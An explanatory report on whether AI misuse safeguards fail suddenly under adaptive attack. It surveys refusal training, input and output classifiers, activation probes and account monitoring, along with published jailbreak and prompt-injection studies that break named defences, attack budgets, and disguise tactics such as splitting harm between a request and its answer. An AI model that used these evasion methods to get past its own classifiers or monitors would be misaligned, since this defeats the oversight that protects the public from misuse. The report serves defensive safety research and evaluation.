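# Sudden failure of AI misuse safeguards under adaptive attack

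## How misuse safeguards work and what a cliff edge is

Misuse safeguards are the measures AI companies use to keep their models from giving people harmful help, such as directions for making a biological weapon or code for attacking a hospital's network. Most of these models are large language models, AI systems that answer written requests. Many people use the strongest ones through a company's service, sending requests through a website or programming interface to a model that runs on the company's computers. The company therefore controls everything between the request and the answer, and can place several safeguards along the way.

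Researchers disagree about how these safeguards fail when attackers try harder. They may weaken gradually, so that each extra day of work gets an attacker a little more harmful help, or they may hold against ordinary attackers and then fail almost completely against someone slightly more skilled or patient. Engineers call such an abrupt loss of safety a cliff edge. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to release a model, because a test against ordinary attackers could give the same reassuring result in both cases.

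### The layers between a request and an answer

Suppose a user asks a hosted model to write ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The earliest safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Developers add it because a language model that has only learned from large amounts of text has broad abilities and no built-in safety rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that companies usually combine several methods. They give the model examples of good refusals to imitate, and they reward it for answers that human raters prefer. Some also have an AI system judge the answers against written principles, which is cheaper at scale.

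Refusal training covers everything in the conversation, including earlier turns and attached documents. Its main weakness is that it changes the model's behaviour without removing the underlying knowledge. A model that refuses a blunt request may still comply when the request is reworded, split into smaller steps or placed in a different setting. Developers patch these gaps as they find them, but the patches can make the model so cautious that it refuses ordinary medical questions.

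When the ransomware request arrives, an input classifier reads it before the model answers. The classifier is a separate AI system that labels text as harmful or harmless. Developers can make one quickly by instructing an ordinary language model to judge whether a text is harmful. They can also train a dedicated model on labelled examples, which takes longer but costs less to run over many requests. Either kind should stop a plain request for ransomware.

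Some requests are harder to judge because their harm does not lie in the wording. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described this problem in 2026 when it explained the cybersecurity safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5. Security professionals routinely break into systems, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Their work differs from a crime in who does it and under what authorisation, and a classifier that receives only the text of a request cannot check either. Anthropic chose to block this sort of work on Fable 5 for everyone until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

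If the request passes and the model complies, an output classifier reads the answer. It can run while the model is still writing and stop the answer partway through. The wording of the request matters less at this stage because the classifier evaluates what the model has produced. But a passage of code or chemistry can look harmless by itself and be harmful only as the answer to a particular question, so a company may prefer one classifier that reads the request and answer together. Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic trained from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, are a well-known example of dedicated classifiers.

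Every classifier uses computing time and slows the answer. Smaller classifiers use less computing time but can be less accurate. A linear probe, which uses even less, is a very simple classifier that works on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while it produces text. Probes add almost no delay and can detect a harmful internal state even when the text looks innocent. However, developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the model, and they may perform poorly on cases more complex than their training examples.

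These classifiers miss harm that builds up over many exchanges if each one reads only a single exchange. The last layer, account monitoring, is meant to catch such harm. The company keeps logs, searches them for patterns that the real-time classifiers missed, and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers. In Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, for instance, authorised employees look at flagged content when the automated system's confidence is too low. The company can then end the user's session or, in severe cases, inform the police.

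Human reviewers are probably harder to fool than classifiers in ambiguous cases, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, but they are slow and in short supply. Monitoring also happens after the fact, so a user seeking ransomware may already have it by the time a reviewer opens the log. A user who spreads the work over several accounts leaves only a fragment in each, which is one reason companies consider identity checks. The logs also raise a privacy problem, since most of the people in them have done nothing wrong.

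### How a score becomes a decision to block

A classifier of this kind typically produces a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the text is to break the rules. The company chooses a threshold, and the system blocks everything that scores at or above it. In an example with invented numbers, a service receives 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000,000 harmless ones in a given period, and the company considers three thresholds.

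| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 400 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 10 | 50,000 |

Lowering the threshold always catches more harmful requests, but it also blocks a steeply rising number of harmless ones for each harmful request stopped. The move from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 300 more harmful requests and blocks 4,500 more harmless ones, or 15 for each harmful request stopped. The move from 0.5 to 0.1 stops only 90 more and blocks another 45,000 harmless ones, or 500 for each. At the lowest threshold fewer than 2 per cent of the blocked requests are harmful, so the company can infer very little about a user from a block. Engineers call the share of harmful requests that a classifier catches its recall, and the share of blocked requests that are harmful its precision. In this example, lowering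 the threshold raises recall and reduces precision.

How strictly a safeguard should block depends on how much harm a missed request could do. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk "dual use" work, low-risk dual-use work such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign requests. Dual-use work is useful to both attackers and defenders. The classifiers aim to block the first two groups. Anthropic expects to allow many low-risk dual-use requests, but it deliberately blocks a large fraction of them, along with some benign requests. It calls these blocked but probably harmless requests its "safety margin", and it made this group larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. This report calls the group the over-blocking band and keeps "margin" for its engineering sense.

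The table's column of missed requests counts harmful requests as users ordinarily write them, which limits what it can show about sudden failure. An attacker can search for a version of the request that scores below the threshold, and needs to find only one. A lower threshold leaves fewer such versions to find, but the miss rate does not show how long the search would take. A classifier that misses 1 per cent of ordinary harmful requests might withstand a determined attacker for anywhere from an afternoon to a year.

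### Jailbreaks and how testers count them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, put this formally. Let *p* be a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation *T* to it, which produces a new request *T(p)*, and the model *M* answers. A judge, which may be a person or a program, then decides whether the answer fulfils the original request. The jailbreak succeeds if

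Judge( *M*( *T(p)* ), *p* ) = true.

The judge compares the answer with *p*, not *T(p)*, because the transformation may hide the attacker's purpose. In the survey, *M* is the safety-trained model alone. For a hosted service, *M* must also include the classifiers, because harmful text that an output classifier blocks never reaches the attacker.

A jailbreak is narrow if *T* works for one specific behaviour and little else. It is universal if the same *T* works for most harmful requests in a domain, for example most questions about making malicious software. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can stop searching, but one with a narrow jailbreak has to start again for nearly every new question.

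Companies look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a safeguard to find its weaknesses. In a static test, the testers run a fixed collection of known attacks. Such a test is cheap and easy to repeat, and it lets a company compare its safeguards over time. But it can overstate a safeguard's strength, since the developer may have trained the safeguard on those attacks or similar ones. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the method in response to the particular defence. This does not require inside access. Xu and colleagues describe a "black-box" attacker who can only send requests and read the responses, and who gains useful information even from a refusal.

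Testers usually report an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful questions on which the safeguard eventually fails. In another invented example, testers try 100 harmful questions 20 times each, and 40 of the 2,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 2 per cent. The rate per question is 40 per cent if the successes fall on 40 different questions, but 2 per cent if they all fall on the same two. If a company published only "2 per cent", readers would have almost no way to tell whether the safeguard had failed on two questions or on 40.

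Xu and colleagues criticise the success rate more broadly. An attack can score well in one run and fail to repeat the result in the next, and two attacks with similar rates can exploit different weaknesses that need different repairs. They compared 13 attacks and 5 defences on a wider set of measures, and report that these often contradicted the conclusions that the success rate alone would have supported. A success rate from a static test also describes only one level of attacker effort, usually an unstated one, which limits what it can show about sudden failure.

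### Cliff edges and the design basis

The idea of a cliff edge comes from nuclear engineering. The 2022 edition of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) nuclear safety glossary defines a cliff-edge effect as an instance of "severely abnormal conditions caused by an abrupt transition" from one state of a facility to another, following a small deviation in a parameter or a small change in an input. The result is out of proportion to its cause. If a plant lost a tenth of its cooling when a river rose by a tenth, the loss might be serious, but it would not be a cliff-edge effect because it would be proportionate to the rise.

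The related term "design basis" means the range of conditions and events that engineers explicitly design a facility to withstand without exceeding its authorised limits. The facility may also cope with conditions outside that range, because engineers often build in more strength than they need, but this isn't guaranteed.

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast illustrates both ideas. According to the IAEA's 2015 report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, engineers had designed the plant's sea barriers for a tsunami of at most 5.5 metres. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. That loss was within the design basis, and emergency diesel generators started automatically and restored power to all six units. The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake and ran up to a height of 4 to 5 metres, and the barriers held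 it back. About ten minutes later a second wave ran up to 14 or 15 metres. It flooded the seawater pumps that cooled most of the generators, as well as the lower floors that held generators, distribution panels and switchgear. Only one of the plant's 13 diesel generators kept working, an air-cooled machine at Unit 6 in a separate building on higher ground. Units 1 to 5 lost all AC power. Their designers had provided for eight hours without it, but at Units 1 and 2 the blackout lasted more than nine days. The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 overheated and melted.

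The plant had at least two generators for every unit. The extra generators protected it against the breakdown of one machine but did little against water that reached nearly all of them at once. Engineers call the loss of several layers of protection for one shared reason a common-cause failure. The usual remedy is diversity, which means using backups that differ in working principle, manufacturer or design team, so that a single event is less likely to disable them all. The surviving generator at Unit 6 differed from most of the others in this way, and its location also helped.

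Fukushima is an imperfect example of a cliff edge because the second wave was more than two and a half times as high as the design assumed, which is not a small deviation. The edge was somewhere between the heights of the two waves, at the level where water first reached the electrical equipment. Engineers did not need to know that level as long as the sea stayed below 5.5 metres.

For an AI safeguard, the equivalent of the design basis is the assumed attacker, meaning the skill, time, money and access that a company built and tested the safeguard to withstand. When companies model threats, they already use the capabilities and resources they expect of an attacker to guide their choice of safeguards. The margin is how far an attacker can exceed those assumptions before the safeguard fails. According to SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards*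 (2024), nuclear engineers learned from the accident that plants need margins against hazards larger than the design basis, that those margins must be large enough to avoid cliff edges, and that the levels of defence must be independent of one another. The same concern led to the stress tests of European plants after 2011.

Assumptions can also go out of date while a system is running. According to the International Business Times, the IAEA found that TEPCO, which operated the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had higher estimates of tsunami height before the accident but took no interim measures, and that the Japanese regulator did not require it to act promptly. Assumptions about attackers can go out of date faster than assumptions about tsunamis, because methods spread between people and attackers get better tools.

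The comparison is imperfect. Unlike a tsunami, an adaptive attacker looks for the weakest point in the defense, so the load on an AI safeguard depends partly on the safeguard itself. Attacker effort is also harder to measure than wave height, because it comes in hours, money, numbers of requests and expertise, and there is no agreed way to convert one into another. Finally, a flood at one plant doesn't spread to the next, but once a skilled person finds and publishes a jailbreak, it is available to people who could never have found it themselves.

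### Two things to measure

Whether safeguards fail suddenly is easier to test as two separate questions, one of which concerns the chance of a break. Let *e* be the effort an attacker spends, in any unit, and let *P(e)* be the probability that the attacker finds at least one working jailbreak. In an invented example, *P* is 2 per cent for each of two services at ten hours of effort. At twelve hours, it is 3 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other. Testers who stop at ten hours will rate the two services the same, although the second is at a cliff edge. To tell them apart, testers need to measure *P* at several levels of effort, including levels beyond those they assume an attacker will spend.

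The other part is how much a jailbreak unlocks, which testers can express as a share of the harmful questions in a domain. This can produce a cliff edge even when *P(e)* rises slowly and smoothly. If the first successful jailbreak unlocks 90 questions in 100, the attacker goes at once from almost no harmful help to nearly all of it. If it unlocks one question in 100, the company has lost little and has some time to repair the gap.

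Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks alongside its account of the Fable 5 classifiers. The scale partly separates what an attacker gains from how hard the jailbreak is to find and use. Two of its four axes rate the gain, by how far the jailbreak takes the attacker beyond existing tools and how many distinct tasks it works on. The other two rate how much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero on the last axis, and one that is already public gets the full score. Anthropic then adds the four scores, so a broad jailbreak that is very hard to find can end up at the same level as a narrower one that anybody can look up. The total may be good enough for deciding which report to deal with first, but it doesn't show whether a jailbreak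 is dangerous because it is easy or because it is broad.

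## The case that safeguards collapse once attackers adapt

One view is that most misuse safeguards stop little beyond known attacks, so they fail almost completely once a capable attacker studies them. The argument is that a developer designs and tests a safeguard before releasing it or publishing a paper about it, and the attacker starts work only afterward, with the finished safeguard to experiment on. The developer could not test against attacks that nobody had invented yet, so a low attack success rate before release mostly shows that the safeguard stops the attacks its designer already had in mind.

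*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes this case most fully. Its 14 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all sell access to models that need such safeguards. They borrow a rule that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century, which is to assume that the enemy knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. By this rule, a defence should be judged only by how well it withstands the strongest attacker, who adapts to it and whose resources are not artificially limited. They argue that most tests of language-model defences fall well short of this standard, because some are static and others run a standard attack program with little computing power and never adjust it to the defence.

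Developers who train a safeguard on known attacks hope it will also stop new ones. In most of machine learning, new cases tend to resemble old ones and even partial success is useful, but an attacker has every reason to look for a case unlike the training examples. Nasr and colleagues report that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. They conclude that no experiment can show a defence to be robust, and that a tester can only try hard to break it and "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

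*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language-model safety tests go wrong, argues that any measured robustness depends heavily on how much effort the testers allowed, because an attacker needs only one working technique. The argument that safeguards collapse is about adaptation, though, which takes more than persistence. Someone who rephrases a request until the model stops refusing has adapted to the model, but perhaps not to a separate monitor that watches it. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) counts an attack on a monitored model as adaptive only if the attacker also exploits knowledge of the monitor.

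This pessimism draws on earlier research on image classifiers. Researchers have known since about 2013 that small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and many proposed defences. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that a number of these defences merely hid the information that standard attacks relied on, and failed once the attacker adjusted. Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke a further set of published defences with adaptive attacks in 2020. *Yet another broken defense* (Carlini, 2024) described a defence from a paper accepted at a leading conference that failed three times, each time because of a change to one line of code, and the last time after its developers had supplied a fix. In 2023 Andy Zou, Carlini and others published the first universal jailbreaks for language models that also transferred from open models to models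 available only through a company's service. Nasr and colleagues think that testers of language-model defences have forgotten the lesson of the image research, and that their adaptive testing is now worse than the image researchers' was a decade ago.

### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences of four kinds. Only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks by the user. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material, such as an email or a calendar entry, that the model reads while working for someone else. The last column of the table gives the share of test cases in which an adaptive attack succeeded after many attempts on each case. Where a defence is added to a separate model, the figure is for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

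| Family | Defence | What it does | Cases broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds an instruction optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
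| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Does the same for models that use software tools | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI Detector | Classifies text as an attack or harmless | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | Classifies text as an attack or harmless | 94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Classifies text, with training meant to reduce false alarms | 71% |
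| Filtering | Model Armor | Classifies text; a proprietary Google product | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the model still completes a hidden dummy task | 100% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the task again with a different request and compares the model's actions | 89% |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero. Part of the gap comes from the tests. A fixed attack template, run on Gemini 2.5 Pro alongside the adaptive attacks as a check, succeeded in at most 28 per cent of cases against any of the seven outside defences, and in none against PIGuard or MELON.

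The researchers used four kinds of attacker. The first was an existing program that needs access to a model's internals, and they ran it only against RPO. The second was a language model that was given the methods section of the paper on each defence and learned from its own successes and failures. It made 32 series of five attempts on each test case. The third was an automated search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed and refined attacks, with a limit of 800 queries for each of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks such as handling email, messages and travel bookings. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

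People did better than the programs. Of the 29 scenarios that both the competitors and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69 per cent. This comparison favours the people because it sets a crowd's combined results against a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

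The competition also shows why the choice of success rate matters. In one scenario, 11.1 per cent of submissions succeeded against a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, and 0.4 per cent succeeded when MELON protected it. Some attacks still worked, so by the paper's standard the defence failed. A company that bans users after a few suspicious attempts might still find MELON useful, because it stopped about 27 of every 28 attacks that would otherwise have worked. But it did not help GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, where the success rate was 1.9 per cent without MELON and 2.4 per cent with it.

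The study includes one direct example of an abrupt failure. Against Data Sentinel, the learning attacker scored poorly at first, found a few partial successes midway through its training, and then improved very quickly. The same attacker's score against other defences rose smoothly. These results track progress over the attacker's training, however, and the exercise was not repeated with many attackers to see how the chance of a break grows.

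A later test on a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, found the same kind of gap with lower numbers. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign all scored well on 420 static cases, but adaptive attacks succeeded on up to 50 per cent of 40 cases. The researchers picked those 40 because they were vulnerable, so the figure probably overstates how often such attacks would succeed in general.

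### Why some defences did better

PIGuard was the hardest of the 12 defences to break. The automated search succeeded in 71 per cent of cases when PIGuard protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, 61 per cent with Meta's Llama-3.3 70B and 49 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard may have done better partly because it blocks so much. Gemini completed 74 per cent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks without a defence but only 39 per cent with PIGuard, and the researchers doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if it were tuned to a false-alarm rate that users would accept. Over-blocking can't fully explain the result, though, because the Protect AI Detector also cut Gemini's performance to 39 per cent and still let attacks through in 90 per cent of cases. The researchers don't say what else made the difference.

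MELON was harder to break when the attacker didn't know its design. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76 per cent of cases without any information about the design and in 95 per cent once it had the paper and the implementation. A published defence loses this advantage as soon as the attacker reads about it.

The underlying model mattered more than most of the defences around it. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75 per cent of cases with no defence and in 47 to 81 per cent with one, depending on the defence. It did slightly better against the model with the Protect AI Detector than against the model alone. The authors believe that a larger budget would raise the rates against this model too. They did not test this, but it is plausible because the competitors succeeded on every shared scenario.

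Nasr and colleagues left out of the trial defences that make an AI agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted material, so that hidden instructions arrive too late to change what it does. They excluded these defences because their attacks would be certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such defences suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce what the agent can do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a related approach, which limits an agent's actions from outside the model. It reports attack success of 4.2 per cent in the ordinary test and 2.6 per cent under adaptive attack, though this is a preliminary result with a sample size of three.

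If that result holds up, adaptive attacks don't defeat every kind of protection. It is less reassuring about misuse, though. In a prompt injection, an honest user's request defines the task, and a designer can restrict the agent to that task. When the user is the attacker, the task itself is harmful, so the system has to judge the request.

### Safeguards that read a model's internal states

Some designers have hoped to avoid this problem by examining the model's activations. They reason that an attacker can disguise the wording of a request but may find it harder to disguise the activations it produces. One such defence, JBShield, uses activations to decide whether a prompt is a jailbreak, and its designers reported that in some settings no attack succeeded.

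Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, tested the claim on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, with full access to the model and full knowledge of the defence. Across five configurations, they got past JBShield's detector on between 40.6 and 53.4 per cent of harmful requests, counting only the requests for which their program produced a candidate attack. When they also switched on the JBShield component that steers the model back towards safe behaviour, their best result in the same configurations was 30.7 per cent. Recalibrating the detector with more or fewer examples did not fix it, and the rate at which attacks got past it ranged from 43.6 to 64.1 per cent. This is a severe failure for a defence that had reported a zero success rate for attacks, although about half of the attempted requests still failed despite the attacker's full access and knowledge.

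They then built a replacement that checks several layers of the model's computation. The attack that had beaten JBShield never succeeded against it. New attacks designed for the replacement succeeded on at most 7 per cent of requests and needed about 13 times as many steps. However, the replacement was worse than JBShield at catching some familiar attacks. It detected 58 per cent of one standard type of fluently written jailbreak, compared with JBShield's 77 per cent. The 7 per cent figure also comes from the defence's designers attacking their own work. By the reasoning of Nasr and colleagues, readers should treat it as provisional until outsiders have tested the defence.

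Other 2026 tests of activation probes had similar results. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied a probe that ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 93 per cent of the time. It blocked none of an adaptive attacker's prompts. On the same model, a separate classifier that read the text cut the attacker's success from 74 per cent of harmful requests to 3 per cent. A different kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded against that classifier on 19 per cent. The models were small and several years old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current commercial services. The ranking of the two attacks is more informative, since the one with the smaller budget succeeded about six times as often.

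In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a probe that had caught every ordinary prompt injection caught only 48 per cent after an attacker with full access optimised against it. The same attack barely affected a separate, initially weaker text classifier, whose catch rate fell from 63 to 60 per cent.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The results informed the probes that now guard public versions of Gemini. The selected probe missed 2.4 per cent of harmful requests disguised with publicly known jailbreaks, but 42 per cent of harmful requests that another AI model had freshly rewritten. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier in place of the probe, missed 9 and 21 per cent respectively. Some of these misses occurred because the researchers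 counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack when they set the threshold. They write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite Nasr and colleagues for the view that doing so may be impossible.

A trial in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) goes against this trend. An AI model rewrote records of harmful agent activity to get them past a misuse monitor, but it succeeded on at most 5 of 40 records in any setting, and attempts after the second round added no successes. When the model could change the whole record, it removed the harm itself 30 to 60 per cent of the time. This was an easy test for the monitor because the attacker could only edit finished records, not choose different actions. The attacking model had also written the original records. Even so, the monitor kept some resistance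 when the attacker changed prompts, models or the number of attempts, which would be unexpected if safeguards generally collapsed under adaptive attack.

### Prototypes and privileged attackers

The 2025 study is weaker evidence about commercial misuse safeguards than its headline suggests. Many of the 12 defences were research prototypes, and the authors tested each one on its own. They say that combining several detectors did not help, but they report no separate figures for this. Three of the four filters were small text classifiers that their developers had adapted from BERT, a 2018 language model. More importantly for misuse, the authors tested all four filters against prompt injection. The study therefore did not test whether a classifier can stop a user's own harmful requests, which is the job of the input and output classifiers around a hosted model.

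In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported the first automated attack to succeed against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The attack took about $330 and 660,000 queries, after months of development, and used accounts that were exempt from banning.

The attackers in the 2025 study also had advantages that a member of the public would lack. The automated search received each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, which showed whether a failed attempt had come close. A user of a commercial service normally learns only that the system blocked the request. No one closed the attackers' accounts after dozens of suspicious queries, and the learning attacker began with a description of each defence.

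Nasr and colleagues answer that security testing ought to work this way. A defender can't count on keeping a design secret or on facing only attackers with few resources, so a test that gives the attacker these advantages measures the defence itself. They add that privileged access was not decisive, since the competitors had only limited information and feedback, did not know whether a defence was present, and still defeated every challenge. They accept that some systems, such as good encryption, are secure because breaking them takes too much computation, but not that a defence qualifies if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can beat it in 24 hours. They still recommend filters as one part of a larger defence, because filters can stop unsophisticated attackers.

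The reply is convincing about secrecy but less so about the difficulty of attacks. The authors state that they wanted to learn whether each defence works, not to measure how hard it is to break. A company that expects a particular kind of attacker needs to know that difficulty. A safeguard that takes a criminal a day on a rented cluster to break has failed by the authors' standard, yet it could keep out most of the people who would otherwise try. *EvalSafetyGap* is more cautious than the 2025 study. It interprets the high success rates as a sign that robustness is bounded, which leaves open the possibility that the bound is hard to reach.

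Most of the defences in the study hindered attackers even less. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the automated search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first success. With Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching it needed 14, with MELON 20, and with PIGuard 46. These medians leave out the cases where the search never succeeded, so they understate how much PIGuard helped. The omission barely affects the medians for the prompting defences, which failed in nearly every case and added only about one query to the search.

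## The case that layered safeguards raise the cost of attack step by step

Companies that sell access to the most capable models combine several safeguards rather than rely on a single defence of the kind that Nasr and colleagues broke. They think that getting past these safeguards can take an attacker many hours, which would keep out most, though not all, of the people who might misuse a model. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary from January 2026, Anthropic concedes that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. It aims to make any jailbreak people find either narrow or very expensive, and to catch many of the attackers who keep trying by monitoring accounts.

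An invented example shows how layered safeguards are supposed to slow an attacker. The attacker needs answers to 100 questions but can find only narrow jailbreaks, each of which takes five hours to find and answers one question, so the project takes 500 hours. If each search also carries a 2 per cent chance that the company notices and closes the account, the attacker has about a 13 per cent chance of finishing. Someone with a universal jailbreak would search only once and avoid most of this work and risk, which is why Anthropic considers universal jailbreaks the greatest danger.

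OpenAI takes a similar position in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on three models it released in July. It argues that severe harm requires several successful steps, so it has placed barriers along the way and expects an attacker who gets past one to meet another. This helps only if the same trick doesn't defeat several barriers at once. OpenAI trains the models to refuse harmful requests. On the two more capable models, classifiers that work on activations can stop an answer while the model is writing it. Other systems scan some conversations for unsafe output and search across conversations for patterns that no single exchange would reveal. OpenAI also plans to reserve the most sensitive biology and cybersecurity abilities for defenders it trusts.

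According to OpenAI, the cybersecurity safeguards on Sol, the most capable of the three models, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Some of the extra blocking affects innocent users, who can retry a prompt on a weaker model. The company also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. These figures show that OpenAI has become stricter and searched extensively for weaknesses, but not how long an attacker would need. For GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, OpenAI reports further gains from new training techniques, and the model can refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as a possible high risk.

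Google DeepMind has been more guarded, and the researchers who developed its Gemini probes did not claim the probes would hold off adaptive attackers. Google also helped found the Frontier Model Forum, which has released a draft framework for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, as Tom's Hardware reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Like Anthropic's draft scale, the framework adds up four scores for what an attacker gains and how easily. It differs by limiting the total according to the gain in capability, so a technique that offers nothing beyond existing tools can't earn a high rating just because it is easy to use. The forum advises against relying on the draft while it collects comments. Companies that grade jailbreaks this way assume that safeguards fail by degrees.

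### Training a classifier from written rules

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from Anthropic's classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company makes them. The process starts with a constitution, a list of principles that define which kinds of content to allow and which to block. The constitution allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude uses it to write many sample requests and answers in each category. The researchers vary these samples by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They then train an input classifier and an output classifier on these samples and on harmless queries from a contractor, which teach the classifiers to leave ordinary requests alone.

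Because the training data comes from written rules, the company can respond to a new attack by changing the rules and generating more data. This should make repairs fast, since the company doesn't have to collect real examples first. The problem that Nasr and colleagues describe remains, however, because the rewritten samples still imitate known jailbreaks.

### The tests of 2025

Anthropic first invited outsiders to break a prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that produced detailed answers to all ten. However, the prototype blocked too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power, so it might not have been practical to offer to customers.

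The company then built a more lenient version that needed less computing power, and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They increased computing use by 23.7 per cent. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

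These two results concern different systems. People attacked the prototype, while the 4.4 per cent comes from a static test of its replacement. Anthropic designed some of the test prompts to get around classifiers, so the test was harder than one made up only of old jailbreaks. It still couldn't show what a person could do after a week of studying the system.

In a seven-day public challenge in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chat interactions trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. A second was a borderline case, because the participant had to feed in parts of the last answer and rework the method for some other questions. The other two also got detailed answers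 to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total. Its 2026 summary attributes the universal jailbreak to a "bug bounty", but the 2025 account places it in this public challenge.

Attackers found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, which supports Anthropic's claim that the classifiers make attacks laborious. The timing is less reassuring, because everyone failed for five days and then four people succeeded within two. The problem may take most of a week to solve. Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have attracted better attackers or persuaded people to keep going.

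Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to test the instructions by following them. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a real service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as it found them. Both points are fair, although an attacker with some training in chemistry could probably judge many answers without testing them in a laboratory.

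### Classifying the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in further testing, attackers could make a request and its answer each look harmless in isolation, even though the two together were plainly harmful. The original output classifier could not detect this because it checked answers without the requests.

Such disguises also make the model worse at its task. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74 per cent correctly, but only 32 and 49 per cent under two of the attacks. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive bad advice. Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, don't rely on this, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce accuracy less. The UK's AI Security Institute found this in its own testing, where its universal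 jailbreaks extracted answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025).

Anthropic responded by replacing the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier. It scores the request alone, then keeps scoring the request and answer together as the model writes. This made it harder for attackers to find disguises that worked, but the new classifier cost 50 per cent more to run than the original pair because a larger model had to read every answer.

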